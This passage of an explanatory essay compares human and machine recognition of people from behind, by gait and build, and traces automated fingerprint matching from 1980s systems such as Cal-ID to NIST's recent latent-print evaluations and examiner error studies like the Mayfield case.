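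Even a program that ignores clothes may not be using the walk. GaitSet ignores the order of the frames, so it can use the shapes a body takes during a stride but not their timing, and a wiggle is largely a matter of timing. Programs that work only from the body's pose also do worse. *MHRGait* (2026) reports a record for such programs on CCPG, an average of 68.2% over four kinds of change, against 94.8% for IDWorld. Much of the difference must come from build, hair and other details that a skeleton leaves out. Even a skeleton retains some of the build, since long legs put the knees and hips higher. The name "gait recognition" is therefore slightly misleading for the best programs, and people who say they knew someone by her walk may also have relied partly on other things.

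IDWorld addresses Feynman's problem of changed circumstances. During training, Ye and colleagues had an image editor redraw each person in a plain gray outfit, from the side and from behind, and also made a bare silhouette and a close-up of the head. IDWorld learned to predict, from the original film, the numbers that a network would compute from each of those pictures. After training it needs no redrawn pictures, which cuts the time from 67 milliseconds a frame to about 6. It can then compare two people as if both wore gray and had their backs to the camera. It weights each comparison according to how the two films differ, so the side and back views count for more when the cameras stood at different heights. With the same 30 frames from each film, this raised the hit rate after a complete change of clothes from 81.1% to 86.0%.

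### Jack, far away and from behind

The first programs to recognize people from behind worked on photo albums. In 2015 Facebook's AI laboratory built one that used hair, clothing, body shape and pose when it could not make out a face. Yann LeCun, who ran the laboratory, said that people have characteristic aspects even from the back. His example, quoted in Benton's *Facebook can recognize you even if your face isn't visible*, was Mark Zuckerberg, easy to spot because he "always wears a gray T-shirt". Such a clue is less useful once a person changes clothes, and a German system from the following year had the same weakness. Biometric Update's *Researchers develop method to identify people even when faces are hidden* reports that it was 69.6% accurate when the album held an average of 1.25 clear pictures of a person's face, and 91.5% accurate when it held ten, but the task became much harder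 when the photographs came from different events and people had changed their clothes.

The closest thing to a real test of Feynman's Jack example is BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range), a research program of the US intelligence agencies. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) describes its aim as recognizing people from 300 meters or more through shimmering air that distorts the picture, or from towers and drones that look down at a steep angle. A head about 15 centimeters wide, seen from 300 meters, spans 1.7 sixtieths of a degree. A person with normal eyesight can separate details about one sixtieth of a degree apart, so to the naked eye the head is less than two dots across. At 30 meters it would be about 17 dots across, which fits Feynman's description of Jack better.

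BRIAR's cameras have long lenses, so the programs get more than two dots, but no single clue is reliable at that range. FarSight, the system in *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025), combines face, walk and body shape. NIST also tested its face recognition on BRIAR's videos in 2025. Feynman was probably combining weak clues too when he recognized Jack by his hair and the back of his head.

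Machines have almost certainly passed people at recognizing a walker from the joints alone. The program in *MHRGait* put the right person first 67.8% of the time on the collection of 1,050 people. Cutting and Kozlowski's viewers were right 38% of the time when choosing among six friends. The program had trained on a great many walks, while the viewers had hardly seen such a film before, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Machines can also learn more walks than people can, since nobody could learn those of a thousand strangers.

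Recognizing Jane on the street differs from the rank-1 tests. Feynman had known her for some time, and he would also have noticed when the woman coming towards him was somebody else. The rank-1 tests don't check for that, because the right person is always on file. A fair contest would give a program and the walkers' friends the same videos, with new clothes, hidden faces and some strangers mixed in. None of the gait collections described here includes scores from such viewers. The Glasgow students came closest, and they did very badly once the black rectangle covered the lecturers' heads.

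## Matching fingerprints: a case nearly solved when Feynman spoke

Feynman's last example was the work of a clerk in a fingerprint department, who compares two prints and decides whether they came from the same finger. Feynman thought this was still hard for a computer but "almost possible", which he did not say about recognizing Jack or Jane.

Matching fingerprints is harder than it looks because two prints of the same finger differ, for reasons Feynman lists in Veisdal's transcript. The finger may be dirty. It may land at a different angle or press harder, which moves the ridges, and one part may get squashed more than another. The owner may also have grown a wart since the last print. The computer, which Feynman called a "blind filing clerk", has to work out where the center of the print is and which way the finger was turned. Feynman said all this was too much for it, or at least too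 slow to be practical. He admitted, "I don't know where they stand", and said that engineers were making fast progress.

They had got further than he thought.

### The Night Stalker's print

In the summer of 1985 a serial killer known as the Night Stalker was terrorizing Los Angeles. Investigators found a stolen orange Toyota that he had probably used. Orange County technicians built a tent of plastic sheeting over the car and filled it with superglue fumes, which stick to fingerprint residue and turn it white. A smudged print from the car went to the state Department of Justice in Sacramento, which was setting up an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) called Cal-ID.

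According to Time magazine, this was Cal-ID's first assignment, and the system found a match in three minutes. The print belonged to Richard Ramirez, a 25-year-old drifter with a record of drug and car-theft arrests. A crowd in East Los Angeles caught him on 31 August, less than four weeks before Feynman's September talk. A jury later convicted him of 13 murders.

The match involved some luck. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics (1987) explains in *Automated Fingerprint Identification Systems* that Cal-ID's staff had started with people born in 1960 or later, and Ramirez was born in February 1960. If he had been a few months older, the computer would not have had his prints.

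Other police forces had started earlier. Houston's had used an AFIS since about 1980, and the FBI had been automating its fingerprint files since the early 1970s. The early results were good, especially for rolled prints, the full prints that police take by rolling each finger from side to side. Managers of the new systems estimated that when a person was on file, a search with rolled prints found them about 98% of the time. In two surveys, the figures for searches by hand were 60–65% and 74%. The managers may have been biased, since they were judging expensive systems of their own, but the gap is large enough that the new systems would still come out ahead if the managers had exaggerated a good deal.

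Latent prints, the partial and often smudged ones people leave by accident, are harder. In the first year of its system, San Francisco's police department searched for matches to 5,514 of them and identified 1,001, or 18%. Many of the others probably came from people who were not on file, so a fairer measure is how many cases the police solved by identifying latent prints, which rose from 58 the year before to 816. One of the killings they cleared dated from 1978, when an intruder shot Miriam Slamovich in her home and left a perfect print. Detectives had spent thousands of hours looking for its owner by hand, and the computer found a match in six minutes.

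### Why a turned finger still matches

Fingerprint ridges run roughly parallel, but here and there one ends or splits in two. These points are called minutiae. An AFIS finds them in the picture and records each one's position and the ridge's direction there. A good rolled print has 90 or more minutiae, while a latent print has 15 to 20 on average.

Take three minutiae, and let the finger come down a second time, turned by a quarter circle and in a different place on the card:

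| Point | First print | Second print |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (10, 10) |
| B | (3, 0) | (10, 13) |
| C | (0, 4) | (6, 10) |

All the coordinates have changed, so template matching would fail. But A is still 3 units from B and 4 from C, and B is still 5 from C. The ridges at all three points have turned a quarter circle, so the angles between them are also unchanged. A matcher that compares distances and angles can work without locating the center of the print or determining which way up the finger was.

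Pressure changes the distances, though usually not by much. If the finger is squashed a little, B might land at (10, 13.2) and C at (5.9, 10), making the distances about 3.2, 4.1 and 5.2. A matcher that required exact agreement would reject the print, but one with a tolerance of 0.3 would accept all three distances.

Dirt and warts hide some minutiae and create false ones, so the matcher scores how well each print on file fits instead of requiring every point to match. Three matching points are weak evidence, because many strangers will have three minutiae with similar spacing. Twenty points have 190 distances between them, and a stranger's print is very unlikely to match on most of those.

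This handles everything on Feynman's list, at least when the minutiae are visible. People designed the whole procedure, without any training on examples. They managed this for fingerprints and not for faces partly because a print is nearly flat, so no part hides another when it turns, and changes in lighting don't move shadows across it. Fingerprint examiners could also explain what they were doing. Francis Galton had described minutiae in 1892, and examiners had to point them out in court to prove a match. Polanyi observed that we cannot say how we know a face, but examiners could say how they matched prints, so programmers could more or less copy their method.

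### Too slow by hand

Before computers, the slow part of matching fingerprints was finding the right card. Most American police forces used a system that Edward Henry, a British police official, had introduced around 1900. In the system's basic form, a clerk recorded whether or not each finger had a whorl, which gives 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible classes for a set of ten fingers. A clerk with all ten prints could go straight to the right class, but a single print from a window frame only halved the number of classes to search, to 512, even if the clerk knew which finger it came from.

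A San Francisco investigator estimated that comparing one latent print with the city's 300,000 cards would take 33 years at eight hours a day, seven days a week. That comes to about 19 minutes a card, or two minutes a finger.

One of the computer's matching units could compare 500 to 600 prints a second. In its first two phases, Cal-ID put 420,000 cards into the file for latent searches. Its staff left out the little fingers, which seldom produced a match, so each card had eight prints and the file had 3.36 million. At 550 prints a second, one unit would need about 1 hour and 42 minutes to search the file, and four units, each searching a quarter of it, would need about 25 minutes. The Bureau of Justice Statistics reported that a latent search took about half an hour on average, including other delays.

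By 1985, speed was a reason to use the computer. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Link Aids S.D. Police in Fingerprint Checks* reported in July 1986 that state officials could check about 30 prints a day by hand and 2,500 with Cal-ID. The matcher was fast because it compared short lists of numbers. A picture of a rolled print at the usual police resolution has roughly half a million dots, while 90 minutiae, with two coordinates and a direction each, make 270 numbers. The list does the same job as a face embedding, except that people chose what its numbers measure.

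Matching latent prints still took a lot of human work. Before a search, a technician filled in blurred or broken ridges in the picture of the print. Afterwards, a technician compared the computer's best candidates with the print and decided whether any matched. Cal-ID's staff normally looked only at the top candidate for property crimes and at up to three for crimes against people. Feynman's "almost possible" was therefore about right for latent prints, but already out of date for rolled prints.

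### Learning to read a smudge

It is hard to write rules that reliably distinguish a faint ridge from a smear or the grain of a table. Neural networks can learn the difference from examples, but researchers were slower to adopt them for fingerprints than for faces. Oblak, Haraksim and Peer (2026), in *AFID*, mainly blame a lack of data. Researchers had photographs of millions of people's faces, but fingerprints are hard to collect, and NIST has withdrawn several public collections.

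Oblak and colleagues built a network that reduces a print to an embedding of 768 numbers. To get more out of the prints they had, they altered them in many of the ways Feynman mentioned. They rotated the prints to any angle, shifted, resized and blurred them, and covered up parts. They also trained the network on blank pictures and everyday objects so that it would give a low quality score to a picture with no usable print.

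On three NIST collections of latent prints, one of them since withdrawn, the network's rank-1 hit rates were 67.6%, 54.9% and 67.6%, better than those of a commercial program. The network had no training on minutiae at that stage, but Oblak and colleagues could afterwards train a small add-on to read them from its internal results, so it had kept the information that examiners use. Minutiae matching, the older method, is still the most accurate on difficult prints, though it is much slower. One program that combines minutiae with an embedding reached 84.1% on the first of the three collections.

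Commercial programs do better still. NIST tests them in its Evaluation of Latent Friction Ridge Technology (ELFT), where they search a file of about 1.6 million people, most with around twenty impressions each. In July 2026, a program from the Slovak company Innovatrics ranked first of 22, with a rank-1 hit rate of 99.3% (NIST, 2026). The test used only 285 latent prints, so the program missed two. The best program in March 2024 missed about ten, based on its hit rate of 96.5% (NIST, 2024), and the best in January 2026 missed three. A difference of one print is weak evidence that one program is better than another.

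The 285 prints also come from solved FBI cases, which probably makes them easier than average, since a print that nobody could match would not be among them. NIST's *ELFT Report Card innovatrics+0014* (2026) gives the same program's results on larger sets:

| Latent prints | Number | Right person first | Right person not in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, solved cases with examiners' marks | 285 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
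| FBI, all solved cases in the set | 516 | 98.3% | 1.4% |
| Defense Department | 5,257 | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Intelligence research agency | 2,272 | 74.9% | 21.5% |

The Defense Department set shows the progress more clearly because it is much larger. *Friction Ridge Technology Evaluations at NIST* (Fiumara, 2025) compared each company's first entry with its latest. The Japanese company NEC's score rose from 58.9% to 90.4%, and the best program at that time scored 96.2%.

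NIST's *New ELFT Dataset* (2026) reports that certified examiners had judged the prints in the last row of the table good enough for identification, but the program still failed to rank the right person first for a quarter of them. It does worse if it must also recognize when nobody on file matches. With a threshold that allows a false alarm in 1% of searches, it misses about 5% of the Defense Department's prints and 32% of the intelligence agency's.

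None of these results depended on a technician cleaning up the print first. For the 285 FBI prints, NIST also gave the Innovatrics program only the minutiae and other features that examiners had marked, without the picture. The hit rate was 78.9%, compared with 99.3% when the program had the picture, with or without the marks. Companies don't publish how their programs work, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from neural networks, but this program evidently uses a great deal of information in the picture that the marks leave out.

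Speed still matters too. In NIST's *Evaluation of Latent Friction Ridge Technology (ELFT)* (2026), a program from ROC searches the whole file in 102 seconds on one processor core. That is roughly 300,000 prints a second, more than 500 times as fast as a matcher in the 1980s. The Innovatrics program takes 3 hours and 21 minutes, so it is only about five times as fast as the old matcher. The extra time makes it more accurate than ROC's program on the hardest set, where ROC's puts the right person first only 66.3% of the time. A police force that wants both speed and accuracy can divide the file among many processors, as Cal-ID did.

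There is little left to improve in matching full prints. Biometric Update reports that in NIST's 2025 test, an Innovatrics program failed to rank the right person first in 0.05% of searches that used flat impressions of all the fingers. The managers' estimate of 98% in the 1980s implied a miss rate of about 2%, or 40 times as high, although the tests differed.

### The wrong man in Oregon

In most police work an examiner still makes the final decision, and examiners make mistakes. The best-known mistake followed the bombing of commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent a copy to the FBI, whose computer returned 20 candidates. CounterPunch's *The FBI and the Myth of Fingerprints* (2006) reports that the fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon whose prints were on file because he had served in the army. An FBI examiner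 declared a match, and two more confirmed it. So did Ken Moses, a court-appointed independent expert whose 1979 survey had produced the 74% figure for searches by hand. The FBI held Mayfield for two weeks, until Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud.

The Justice Department's Inspector General found in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) that the two men's prints were unusually similar. But the examiners had overlooked "important differences", as the Los Angeles Times quotes him in *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI’s Sloppy Work* (2006). They had also started to see details in the smudged print that they knew from Mayfield's.

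The computer had contributed to the mistake by searching effectively for similar prints. Forensic Resources quotes the Inspector General's warning that searching such a large file with such a powerful program can turn up a "confusingly similar" print. Suppose one finger in ten million looks enough like a particular smudge to fool an examiner. Cal-ID's early file of 3.36 million prints would probably not contain one. A file of 40 million people, with ten fingers each, would contain about 40, and the program would put them at the top of its list.

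The newest large study of fingerprint examiners, *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025), gave 156 working examiners about 100 pairs each to compare, using prints that had come up in searches of the FBI's current file.

| Examiner's decision | Same finger | Different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 62.6% | 0.2% |
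| Not a match | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Latent print unusable | 15.8% | 17.2% |

Examiners were much more likely to miss a true match than to declare a false one. The FBI's first large test, in 2009, had shown the same pattern, with 0.1% false matches and 7.5% wrongly ruled out. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the larger file had made false matches more common. No two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner working independently would probably have caught them. In the Mayfield case, however, the FBI's second and third examiners knew what the first had concluded.

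The false matches behind the 0.2% average were unevenly spread among examiners. To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, count 11,394 decisions on pairs of prints from different fingers. Metacast's *Episode 282*, a podcast about the study, says that 23 of these were false matches and that one examiner made 13 of them. The other examiners together made about one false match per 1,100 decisions.

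How often a declared match is wrong also matters to a court. The examiners declared about 1,800 matches, of which 23 (1.3%) were false. That share depends on how many of the pairs come from different fingers, which in the study was four in five. Max (2026), in *Fingerprint Evidence in Court*, argues that the study did not reproduce the conditions of real casework, and that its averages are a poor guide to errors on particular kinds of comparison. He is right that nobody should read 0.2% as the chance that a given identification is wrong. It is an even worse guide to the chance of error on a print like the one from Madrid, which four experts misidentified.
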